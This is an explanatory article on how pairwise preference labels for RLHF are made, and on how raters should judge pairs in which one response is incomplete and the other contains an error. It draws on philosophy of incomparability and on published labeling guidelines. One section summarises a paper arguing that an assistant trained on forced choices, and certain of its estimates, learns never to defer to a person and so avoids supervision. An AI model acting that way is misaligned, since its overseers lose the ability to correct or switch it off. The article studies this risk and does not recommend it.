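# Comparing two differently flawed responses in pairwise preference labeling

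## How pairwise preference labels are made and used

In pairwise preference labeling, a rater, who may be a person or another model, reads a prompt and two language model responses to it and reports which response is better. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels or more and use them to train chatbots to answer in the way raters prefer. The usual form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), describes as the canonical way to align large language models with human values.

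Preference labels matter most for tasks where no test can check the answer automatically. Developers can often label code by running tests and arithmetic by checking the result, but there is no equivalent check for a letter of condolence or an explanation of inflation. People can still tell which of two letters they would rather receive, usually more easily than they could write a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the relative ease of judging as a core intuition for why preference data works so well.

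In a differently flawed pair, each response is worse than the other in some way that matters, which makes the pair hard to judge. For example, one response may leave out half of what the user asked for, while the other contains a mistake.

### From a prompt to a trained chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known public account of the whole process. It explains how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model that continues text, and trained it on examples of good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model could produce passable responses for raters to compare.

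Next the team generated several responses to the same prompt, which differed because a language model picks its words partly at random. To save time, they showed each rater four to nine responses at once, asked for a ranking, and split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. They did this for about 33,000 prompts. Other projects show the rater only two responses. Some also ask how much better the winner is, though according to Lambert, teams commonly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training.

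The preferred response in a pair only has to be better than the other one. As Lambert points out, all the responses offered may be wrong, so the label "B is better than A" does not show whether B would satisfy anyone.

Raters cannot judge every response a chatbot will produce in training, so the team trained a reward model to stand in for them. This is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the model so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The reward models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for raters whose labels were used in training and 69.6% of the time for raters whose labels were not. Both figures are close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other, 72.6%.

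In the last stage, the chatbot answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot toward answers that score well. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the chatbot drifts far from its starting version. Without that penalty, the chatbot could begin to produce kinds of text that the reward model scores unreliably. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

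Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the labeled pairs without a separate reward model. Training makes the winner of each pair more probable and the loser less probable. Instead of a reward model's score, DPO uses how much more likely a response is under the chatbot than under the starting model.

### The Bradley-Terry model

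To train a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for data from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives Response A the score rA and Response B the score rB, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The reward gap is rA − rB. When the gap is 0, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is 1/2, so raters should split evenly. When the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. A gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1 and 0 lead to the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that the answers their raters had written by hand had an average score of 0.

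Training uses the formula in reverse, estimating scores from choices. For each labeled pair, the developers compute the probability of the rater's verdict under the current scores and take its negative logarithm as the error. The error is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the error, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model currently ranks opposite to the rater.

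Two assumptions come with the formula, and differently flawed pairs put pressure on both.

One assumption is that every response has a single score, the same for all raters, which combines everything they might care about, such as truth, coverage of the question, tone and length. If Response A leads Response C by 1 and C leads Response D by 1, then A leads D by 2, and the formula predicts that 88% of raters will choose A over D even if nobody has ever compared them. Raters therefore don't have to compare every pair. But the scores cannot represent a case in which A beats C, C beats D and D beats A, though Raheja and Pochhi note that human preferences do show such cycles.

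The other assumption is that every pair can be compared. The probabilities that A wins and that B wins always add up to 1, so the model has no separate outcome for a rater who finds neither response better, either because they are equally good or because their merits can't be compared. A prediction of 0.50 must represent both cases, as well as the quite different one in which raters hold firm and opposite views.

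Both assumptions have a longer history in economics. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, traces them to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947: a person whose preferences obey a few axioms behaves as if maximizing a single numerical utility. The axioms include completeness, which requires that the person can rank any two options or call them equal, and transitivity, which rules out cycles. Lambert concludes that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences shift with time and framing and have many dimensions. Still, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call the Bradley-Terry model a common and successful practice, though they remark that it was unclear why a tool for matching players in games should work on responses, most of which are compared with few others.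 DPO relies on the same assumptions, because its training rule is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score rewritten.

### Who labels, and what the guidelines are for

In 2022 OpenAI's labels came from about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI and selected with a screening test. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports from internal documents that the company's projects can now include more than ten thousand contractors. On one project, hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the responses, checking among other things that ChatGPT does not flatter the user.

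Many of today's raters are specialists. Mercor, a firm that recruits professionals to produce training data, says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some of their work doesn't involve comparing responses. One former journalist in the feature first wrote ideal answers with long lists of criteria for them, and later assessed conversations for how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and new holders of advanced degrees among the people who take such jobs.

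Language models also act as raters. A developer gives a model written criteria, the prompt and the responses, and the model returns a verdict. This costs much less than hiring people, and Lambert observes that many teams new to the method turn to AI feedback for that reason. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what share of their labels now comes from models. Some labels credited to people may also come from models, since contractors told Cox of colleagues who lost their jobs for using AI to do the work against the rules. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst response on purpose. Some of the disagreement in preference data is therefore noise, unrelated to how hard the responses were to compare.

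Guidelines are the developer's main means of control over the labeling. The developer and the firm supplying the data agree on a document that sets out what counts as a good response, how to handle awkward cases and which qualities take priority when they conflict. Raters then apply this shared policy instead of their own standards, and a change in the policy can change which response wins. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training labels, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the order for the final evaluation, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they cared about. A rater who followed the instructions both times could therefore have given opposite answers about the same two responses.

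These raters had passed a test, had detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but two of them still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

### The rings question

Suppose a user asks: "Which planets have rings, who first described Saturn's as a ring, and what are Saturn's rings made of?"

Response A reads, in full: "Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune."

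Response B reads: "Four planets have rings: Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. Johannes Kepler was the first to describe Saturn's as a ring. The rings are mostly water ice, with some rock and dust."

Response A is correct but answers only one of the user's three questions, so the user will have to ask again. Response B answers all three but gets one wrong by crediting Kepler, instead of Christiaan Huygens, with first describing a ring around Saturn. A user who trusts it will come away with a false belief.

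Now imagine Response C, which is identical to Response B except that it names Huygens. Each response can be rated on two attributes, that is, respects in which one response may be better than another:

| | Completeness: parts of the question addressed | Accuracy: false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | one of three | none |
| Response B | three of three | one |
| Response C | three of three | none |

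Response C is easy to compare with Response B because C is just as complete and more accurate. B cannot be the better response, however a labeler weighs accuracy against completeness. One response dominates another when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. C therefore dominates B, and it also dominates A, which is equally accurate but less complete.

B is more complete and A is more accurate, but the table doesn't show how much added completeness would make up for a wrong name. A rater needs some other basis for weighing the two. B seems better under OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first, while A is arguably better under the instruction to put truthfulness first.

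Whether one response dominates another also depends on which attributes are compared. If brevity counts, Response A, at four words, beats Response C on it, so C no longer dominates A. Few people would change their verdict because of this, but dominance becomes rarer as more attributes are added. Most real pairs differ a little in many ways. A and B are hard to compare because both of their differences are large enough to matter.

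In the rings question, one response omits something the user needed and the other contains an error. Raters face the same difficulty when they compare a refusal with a mildly harmful answer. For example, a user asks how to open a locked shed, and one response declines to help while the other explains the method without considering whose shed it is. The refusal is safe but useless, and the explanation is useful to both owners and burglars.

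In some pairs, both responses are unacceptable. For example, a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child. One response states an adult dose, and the other recommends a folk remedy and advises against calling a doctor. A rater can still pick the less dangerous response, and training will then raise its score above the other's, although no parent should receive either.

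## What it means when neither response is better

Suppose a rater reads Response A, the correct but bare list of planets, and Response B, the full answer that names the wrong astronomer, and says, "I can't say which is better." That reply fits at least five situations.

| Situation | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | Two copies of Response B, one ending "rock and dust" and the other "dust and rock" | Nothing, since either choice will do |
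| One is better, but the rater can't tell which | Response B against Response C, for a rater who doesn't know whether Kepler or Huygens is right | Looking up the name |
| The rater has no formed preference | A rater who has never considered whether a bare list is a good answer picks B today and A next week | Time to think, or clearer instructions |
| "Better" is vague here | One wrong name in a long answer is tolerable and ten are not, but the word "better" sets no limit in between | A rule that sets the limit |
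| The responses are incomparable | A rater who knows the facts and has thought them over finds neither A nor B better, and doesn't find them equally good either | A decision about whether accuracy or completeness comes first |

Choosing at random does no harm when two responses are equally good. But one of B and C is better, so a random choice is wrong half the time, and a minute with an encyclopedia would have shown which to prefer. If A and B are incomparable, no research will show that one is better, and choosing either reflects somebody's priorities.

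### The small-improvement test

Equality is the easiest of the five to rule out. The argument against it goes back to decision theorists of the 1950s, and its best-known example comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025) recounts it, a person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But the improved legal career still doesn't seem better, so the original two were not equally good.

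The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. In terms of two responses, it runs:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things must also be better than the other.

A rater can test whether two responses are equal by slightly improving one of them. Suppose response A reads "Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune" and A+ reads "Four planets have rings: Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune." A+ makes clear which question it answers but is otherwise no more informative, so most raters should mildly prefer it to A. The rater then compares A+ with B. If the rater now prefers A+, A and B may well have been equal or nearly so. If the rater still can't choose, A and B were not equal by the rater's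 standards.

The improvement has to be large enough to notice but too small to decide the comparison alone. Adding Huygens and the water ice would make A resemble Response C, which beats B whether or not A and B were equal. It also helps to compare a slightly improved B with the original A. If B was already better by too little for the rater to notice, A+ would still fail to beat B, but the improved B would probably beat A.

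### What the test leaves open

Premise 3 is true only if A+ is not better than B. The test can't establish this, because it records only what a rater can see. A rater who has no preference between the two may have failed to notice that A+ is better.

People notice small differences between similar texts more easily than between unlike ones. Suppose A is a list and B is a paragraph, both deserving a score of 5, and A+ is an improved version of A that deserves 5.2. A rater might spot the improvement from A to A+ at once, yet be unable to detect a difference of less than 1 between a list and a paragraph. This rater will prefer A+ to A but fail to rank either against B. By the small-improvement test, A and B would then count as unequal, even though they are equal. Some philosophers think all apparent incomparability is like this, and that with enough knowledge we could judge one member of any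 pair better, worse or equal to the other. Others reach the same conclusion from language. They hold that for any comparative, such as "taller" or "better", one of two things must be at least as tall, or as good, as the other.

The pattern can also arise because "better than" is vague. Espinoza points out in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument fails to separate incomparability from a kind of indeterminacy that may come from this vagueness. If A+ is a borderline case of being better than B, premise 3 is not simply true, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

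A single run of the test also doesn't identify a rater with no formed preference, since someone who answers more or less at random will sometimes choose A+ over A and then say that neither A+ nor B is better. Asking raters the same questions twice is the way to find them.

### Raters without a settled preference

Survey researchers have known about this problem since at least 1964, when Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. They had no opinion but gave one because they were asked. Later work added a milder case, in which people have relevant concerns but form a judgment on the spot from whichever concern comes to mind.

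Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for both in two public datasets: PRISM, where people score chatbot responses out of 100, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a request is. They found pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same rater, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included, since a check on a much larger pool gave 55%.

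In 44 of the PRISM cases the prompt, the response and the chatbot were all the same, and the scores still differed by 15 to 90 points. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the cases by hand:

| What lay behind the inconsistency, in the researchers' judgment | Cases |
|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 |
| A preference put together on the spot | 14 |
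| Confusion about the task | 4 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 |

The second row is closest to the rings question. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply could strike a reader as balanced or as evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side each time. Someone comparing A and B could likewise credit one response for being correct one day and fault it for barely answering the question on another.

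The sorting is weaker evidence than the raw numbers. The researchers put a case in the first row largely because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about such content, so it is no surprise that every case involving greetings and thanks landed there. Raters who read carelessly could produce the same scores. Because the 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, they don't measure how often raters lack a preference.

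A more basic limit is that these raters scored one item at a time. A rater whose use of the scale drifts from day to day may still choose the same response every time two appear side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better. Neither response is clearly better in a differently flawed pair, so the worry about unstable preferences applies more to these pairs than to most. Testing it directly would mean giving the same raters the same pairs twice.

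The inconsistency changed the overall results in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Age, education, politics and personality measures explained little of who was inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling job. Repetition exposes unstable answers but doesn't show whether a rater has no preference or has one that depends on what they happen to notice.

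### Incomparable, on a par, or only vague

Suppose the rater knows the facts, gives the same answer each time, and still finds that neither A+ nor A is better than B. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this judgment.

Raz's 1986 test counts two options as incommensurable when neither is better and a small improvement to one still doesn't make it better than the other. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the present debate to this test. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, for options that are not equally good and neither of which is better.

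Raz also argues from people's attitudes. People are typically indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz holds that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more, because that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason, which he denies. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The argument also carries over poorly to accuracy and completeness, which people trade off without indignation whenever they write a summary. For a pair like A and B, Raz's case therefore has to rest on the small-improvement test.

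If Raz is right, a rater who must choose between A and B may reasonably pick either, and the pick doesn't mean that the chosen response is better. The same rater could choose B over A+ and later choose A over B. Together with the clear preference for A+ over A, these choices form a preference cycle, although each was reasonable.

Chang agrees that such items are neither better, worse nor equal, but she thinks they can still be compared because they stand in a fourth relation, parity. She reserves "incomparable" for items that stand in no positive relation at all. She suggests that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity, because comparing them makes sense, but neither is more creative and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative.

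Chang's chaining argument is meant to show that A and B are still comparable. Applied to the rings question, it would start with Response A, from which we remove one planet at a time until the reply is empty. The empty reply contains no false statements, so B doesn't dominate it, but B is plainly better, which makes the two comparable. We then put the planets back one at a time. Chang's principle is that a small change in a single respect can't make two very different items incomparable if they were comparable before. So B remains comparable with the reply after each planet is restored, and finally with A itself. Since the small-improvement argument has excluded better, worse and equal, A and B must be on a par.

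The reasoning resembles an old puzzle, which concludes that one grain of sand is a heap because removing a single grain never stops a heap from being a heap. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that "is comparable with" is vague in the same way as "heap", and that the chain therefore proves nothing. Chang had anticipated this objection and argued that the phrase is not vague, but Elson thinks this defense fails.

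Parity matters to Chang because she thinks a choice is rational only if some positive relation holds between the options. When options are on a par, a person may choose either, and committing to one gives them a reason to choose the same way next time. A labeling team does something similar when it adopts a guideline that a full answer with one wrong name beats a correct fragment. The guideline makes the labels consistent even if no prior fact made it the right one.

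The moral philosopher John Broome thinks that apparent incomparability is only vagueness. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, he compares "better" with "redder". Among colors running from pure red to bluish purple, those near the red end are redder than a reddish orange, those near the purple end are less red, and some in between are borderline. Genuine incomparability would require a middle zone of colors that are definitely not redder, less red or equally red. Broome argues that "better" has no such zone.

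He used to rely on what he calls the collapsing principle. If A is definitely not better than B, and it is borderline whether B is better than A, then B seems to have the advantage, and the principle counts B as definitely better. If there were a middle zone with blurred edges, the pairs at its edges would fit this description. The principle would turn them all into clear wins, leaving no borderline cases. Borderline cases obviously exist, so he concluded that there can't be a middle zone.

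Broome now concedes that the principle has exceptions. In an example from Elson, someone prefers large countries for holidays but doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is not large, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France might be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But France would definitely be better only if it were definitely large, and it isn't. Broome considers the example contrived, but he no longer bases his argument on the principle.

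He relies more on gradation. If someone improves A step by step, by adding the ice and then the century in which the ring was first described, A seems to come steadily closer to beating B. Vagueness explains this well because, with each step, A beats B on more of the ways of making "better" precise. If there were instead a middle zone where neither response is better, an improved A inside that zone would be no closer to beating B than the original A was.

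Wlodek Rabinowicz defines relations like "better than" by what a person may reasonably prefer. X is better than Y if reason requires everyone to prefer X, and the two are on a par if preferring X and preferring Y are both permissible. A person can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent, or have no preference. Each of these four attitudes is either permissible or not, and at least one must be, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Rabinowicz treats these as logical possibilities and allows that other constraints may rule some out. Johan Gustafsson has objected that Chang's argument for parity as a fourth relation works equally well on preferences. If so, the four attitudes would not be exhaustive.

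*Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz, 2009) also answers Broome by showing that the model can include both vagueness and several kinds of incommensurability. For example, it can be unclear which preferences are permissible. The model can also allow for gradation, since each improvement to A may make it reasonable for more people to prefer A.

If Broome is right and "better" is merely vague between responses A and B, a guideline that says which to prefer makes the word more precise, much as a law does when it sets the age of adulthood. If Rabinowicz is right and A and B are on a par, raters can reasonably prefer either one, so the guideline overrules some raters who made no mistake.

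### Preferences without completeness

Economists have a formal version of the same idea. In 1962 Robert Aumann studied preferences that leave some pairs unranked, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom rules out. He showed that options can still be given numbers so that a preferred option always has the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok made the implication hold both ways by using a set of utility functions instead of one. X is at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected value.

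For responses, each function in the set can be a way of weighting the attributes. With two attributes and a weight w between 0 and 1,

score(X) = w × accuracy(X) + (1 − w) × completeness(X)

Let W be the set of weights that the developer regards as reasonable. Then:

- X is better than Y if no weight in W gives X a lower score and at least one gives it a higher score.
- X and Y are equally good if every weight in W gives them the same score.
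- X and Y are incomparable if some weights in W favor X and others favor Y.

The result is a partial order. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z, but some pairs remain unranked. The number of unranked pairs depends on W. If W contains a single weight, every pair has a winner or is a tie. If W contains every weight from 0 to 1, X is better than Y only when X dominates Y. By choosing a W between these extremes, a developer decides how much disagreement about priorities to leave open.

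The small-improvement pattern follows from this. If clarity is a third attribute and every weighting gives it some positive weight, A+ scores above A under all of them. But the weightings that put B well above A still put B above A+, and those that put A above B also put A+ above B, so A+ and B remain incomparable.

All the rival accounts can use this picture. Broome treats each weighting as one way of making "better" precise, while Rabinowicz treats it as a preference that someone may reasonably have. Both readings can produce the same ranked and unranked pairs, so we can't tell from the labels alone which is right.

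Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that parity can't be represented by giving each response a range of scores. One difficulty arises if two responses are ranked only when their ranges don't overlap. A and A+ are so alike that their ranges would overlap almost entirely, so the method would fail to rank A+ above A.

### Do forced choices build in a false completeness?

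When raters must pick a winner, every pair of responses gets a ranking, including pairs that are incomparable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon conclude that the current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start". Their paper is theoretical, with computer simulations but no human raters.

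They imagine a perfectly rational person with two utilities that sometimes conflict. When forced to choose between incomparable options, this person combines the utilities using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose x leads y by 3 on the first utility and trails by 2 on the second. Then x wins whenever the weight on the first utility is above 0.4. If that weight averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, x wins about 84% of the time. Now suppose z leads y by 0.5 on both utilities. With equal weights, x and z have the same lead over y, but z wins every time. The general formula in the paper is

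P(x preferred) ≈ Φ( average lead / (τ × |lead on first utility − lead on second|) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ measures how much the weight varies. The denominator is largest when the utilities pull in opposite directions. A learner that assumes a single utility will therefore see a careful person with two concerns as someone with one concern who often makes mistakes, particularly on trade-offs.

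This step of the argument is convincing, and it assumes little more than that priorities vary. The next step is less secure. Benavoli and colleagues place the person in a game with an AI assistant that has learned from their choices. The assistant can act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can approve the action or switch the assistant off. The assistant loses nothing by deferring to someone who never errs. If the person seems to err at random and the assistant is certain of what they want, it does better by following its own estimate, so it never defers. On this account, an assistant trained on forced choices learns to avoid supervision.

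The assistant's certainty contributes as much to the problem as the labels do. According to the paper's results, an assistant that tracks its uncertainty may still defer to a person who makes mistakes. In the paper's 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy preferences, the assistant that kept only a single best estimate never deferred.

Allowing people to answer "incomparable" also doesn't solve the problem by itself. The assistant defers again if the person makes no other errors. But if the person also makes ordinary mistakes and the assistant is certain, deferring is still always worse. Raters do make such mistakes, for example when they score the same greeting at 10 and 100.

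Raters would also have to use the "incomparable" answer only for responses they find incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish a person who can't detect a small difference from one with conflicting utilities, but both would decline to choose. Like any other answer format, an "incomparable" button would collect replies from all five situations unless raters could tell them apart. In a simulation where people answered according to two utilities, the method recovered both from 100 choices among 60 options. Benavoli and colleagues did not test it on raters who might press the button because they were tired or had not looked up Huygens.

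The varying weight is also an assumption. Guidelines that put accuracy first keep the weight nearly constant, and raters who follow them will choose A over B every time. Their labels are complete because the developer has already decided which flaw matters more. A reward model trained on those labels learns that decision, but its scores don't distinguish A's win over B from C's win over B, which required no such decision.

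## Weighing a missing part against a factual error

Even if a developer has decided whether accuracy or completeness comes first, raters still have to apply that decision to each pair, and some pairs matter more than others. The rings question has low stakes, but a medical question with the same structure can have high ones. Suppose a patient writes, "I've just started warfarin. Which common painkillers should I avoid, what signs of bleeding should I watch for, and what should I do if I miss a dose?" Warfarin prevents blood clots and makes bleeding more likely.

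The short response reads: "Aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen." The full response reads: "Avoid aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen. Watch for black stools, blood in your urine and severe headaches. If you miss a dose, take a double dose the next day." These responses have the same flaws as Responses A and B, but crediting Kepler is harmless, while a double dose of warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

### A procedure for judging the pair

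A rater can judge either pair in five steps.

1. Find what the user mainly asked for. The rings question has three parts of roughly equal weight. If the user had mentioned a bet about who first described the ring, the name would be the main point, and B would have failed at it.
2. List each response's omissions and errors. It helps to write down what a good response needs before reading either one, because an omission leaves no text on the page to catch the eye. A omits the astronomer and the composition. B omits nothing, so the rater lists its claims as possible errors.
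3. Check the facts. B is right about the planets and about the ice, rock and dust, and wrong about Kepler.
4. Estimate the harm of each flaw if the user relies on the response. Someone who relies on A has to ask again. Someone who relies on B may repeat a wrong name. A patient who relies on the full warfarin response could end up in hospital.
5. Decide which response leaves the user better off, counting what it gets right as well as its flaws. For a curious user, that is probably B. For the patient, it is the short response.

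The third step is easy to skip because Kepler was a famous astronomer of the same century as Huygens, so B looks fine to a rater who doesn't know the answer. A reference answer written in advance saves time but can mislead. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), models marked 624 answers by comparing them with references. They wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but after a mismatch the rater should look the fact up. For example, if the reference for the rings question gave only "water ice", a rater might wrongly mark B down for adding rock and dust.

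The fourth step involves guesswork. Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark whether each output was potentially harmful, but stopped because this took too much speculation about how people would use the text. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a more developed method from medicine. Board-certified physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, in 100 cases drawn from real consultations. They used a single scale for the harm of leaving out an appropriate action and the harm of recommending an inappropriate one. For actions that the physicians considered appropriate or inappropriate, their ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. Experts with a full case can therefore weigh both flaws fairly consistently, but a rater with only a chat prompt knows much less about the user.

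### Why the two flaws are not symmetrical

The best reason for treating a false statement as worse than a gap of similar size is that it harms users without their noticing. A user who reads A knows that something is missing, because they asked three questions and got one answer. They can ask again, which takes a minute. A user who reads B can't tell that the name is wrong unless they already know the right one, and then they wouldn't have needed to ask.

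That reason doesn't apply when the user can't see the gap. Suppose a response to the first part of the rings question reads "Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus." All three planets have rings, but the user will take the list as complete and conclude that Neptune has none. The list amounts to a false claim about Neptune, and a rater should count it as an error. Similarly, a patient who reads "Avoid aspirin and ibuprofen" may buy naproxen. If the response included words such as "for example" or "including", the reader would know that the list wasn't meant to be complete, and the missing item would be an ordinary omission.

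Users also overlook a gap when they don't know what they needed. Someone who describes chest pain and asks how much antacid to take may get a correct dose but no advice to call an ambulance. Because their question was answered, they have no reason to ask again.

Omissions cause much of the harm in medical answers. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools on physicians' requests for specialist advice. Following the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Recommending nothing would have avoided every false statement but risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

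Results from other medical tests are similar. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions and the harm from wrong advice separately. Across six models, the mean score for omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while the mean for wrong advice never exceeded 0.61. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), 29 of 30 models made more omissions than errors. For patients still undergoing their initial tests, the models left out 33.4% of the necessary decisions and got 0.3% wrong.

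These tests don't compare one omission with one error. A long checklist of necessary actions makes omissions easy to find, and a model that recommends little has few chances to be wrong. Still, a rater who always treated an omission as the lesser flaw would misjudge many of these answers. The short warfarin response is unsafe, since the patient may not ask again about the signs of bleeding.

### Published rules and their verdicts

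Ouyang and colleagues published the instructions for their final evaluation, which put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. Raters made an exception when one response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications.

B plausibly meets all three conditions. It answers three questions instead of one, it contains one false statement, and the stakes are low, so B wins even though truthfulness normally comes first. The instructions don't define "slightly", so a rater who considers a misattributed discovery serious could still choose A. The exception doesn't apply to the warfarin question because the patient wants medical advice, so the short response wins there.

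When two responses were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters were also instructed to rank lower the one more likely to harm the user, or to mark a tie if that was unclear. Suppose A had answered all three parts and named Huygens, but had described the rings as mostly iron. A and B would then each contain one error that was unlikely to hurt anyone, so the pair would be a tie. In borderline cases, raters asked themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

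The training instructions, unlike the evaluation instructions, put helpfulness first. B wins the rings question under both, but on the warfarin question the full response now wins under the training instructions, unless the rater decides that dangerous advice can't be helpful.

Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. How often it should refuse depends on the application, and they feared it would refuse harmless requests too. Putting helpfulness first did not make InstructGPT less truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the output should have drawn only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The team did not train a comparison model on labels that put truthfulness first, so we don't know how much truthfulness they gave up.

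*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 pairs that NVIDIA collected with a different rule. Raters rated each response on several axes and also ranked the two, considering first overall helpfulness, then which response better fulfilled everything in the prompt, and then which was more accurate.

Raters also had to weigh mistakes by their impact rather than their number. In the guidelines' example, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. The response that names Spain ranks higher despite its two mistakes, because the user asked for the winner.

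B wins the rings question under these guidelines. Even if a wrong name is no better than a missing one, B deals properly with two of the three questions and A with only one. A could win only if the name were the main point or if the rater thought one wrong name did more damage than two gaps. The warfarin question would go unrated, because raters had to flag any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice rather than rate it. A reward model can therefore learn little from this dataset about weighing flaws where mistakes are most dangerous.

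*Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a paper on searching legal documents, gives a stricter rule in its prompt for a model that compares two answers. Factual correctness comes first and completeness second, so an answer with one wrong fact loses to an answer with none, even if the correct answer is shorter. Under this rule, A beats B, and the short warfarin response beats the full one. The prompt has no exception for small errors, so a response that read only "Saturn has rings" would also beat B.

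Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, also rank criteria in a fixed order. Four models answered 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using passages that the researchers supplied. A further model then labeled each answer on four attributes, and the first attribute on which two answers differ decides between them:

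1. Answer behavior: whether the model attempted an answer.
2. Faithfulness: whether the passages support what the answer claims.
3. Correctness: whether the answer reaches the same conclusion as an expert's.
4. Completeness: whether the answer includes the essential rule, condition or exception.

If the passages don't contain the answer, only the first attribute counts, and the response that declines to answer wins.

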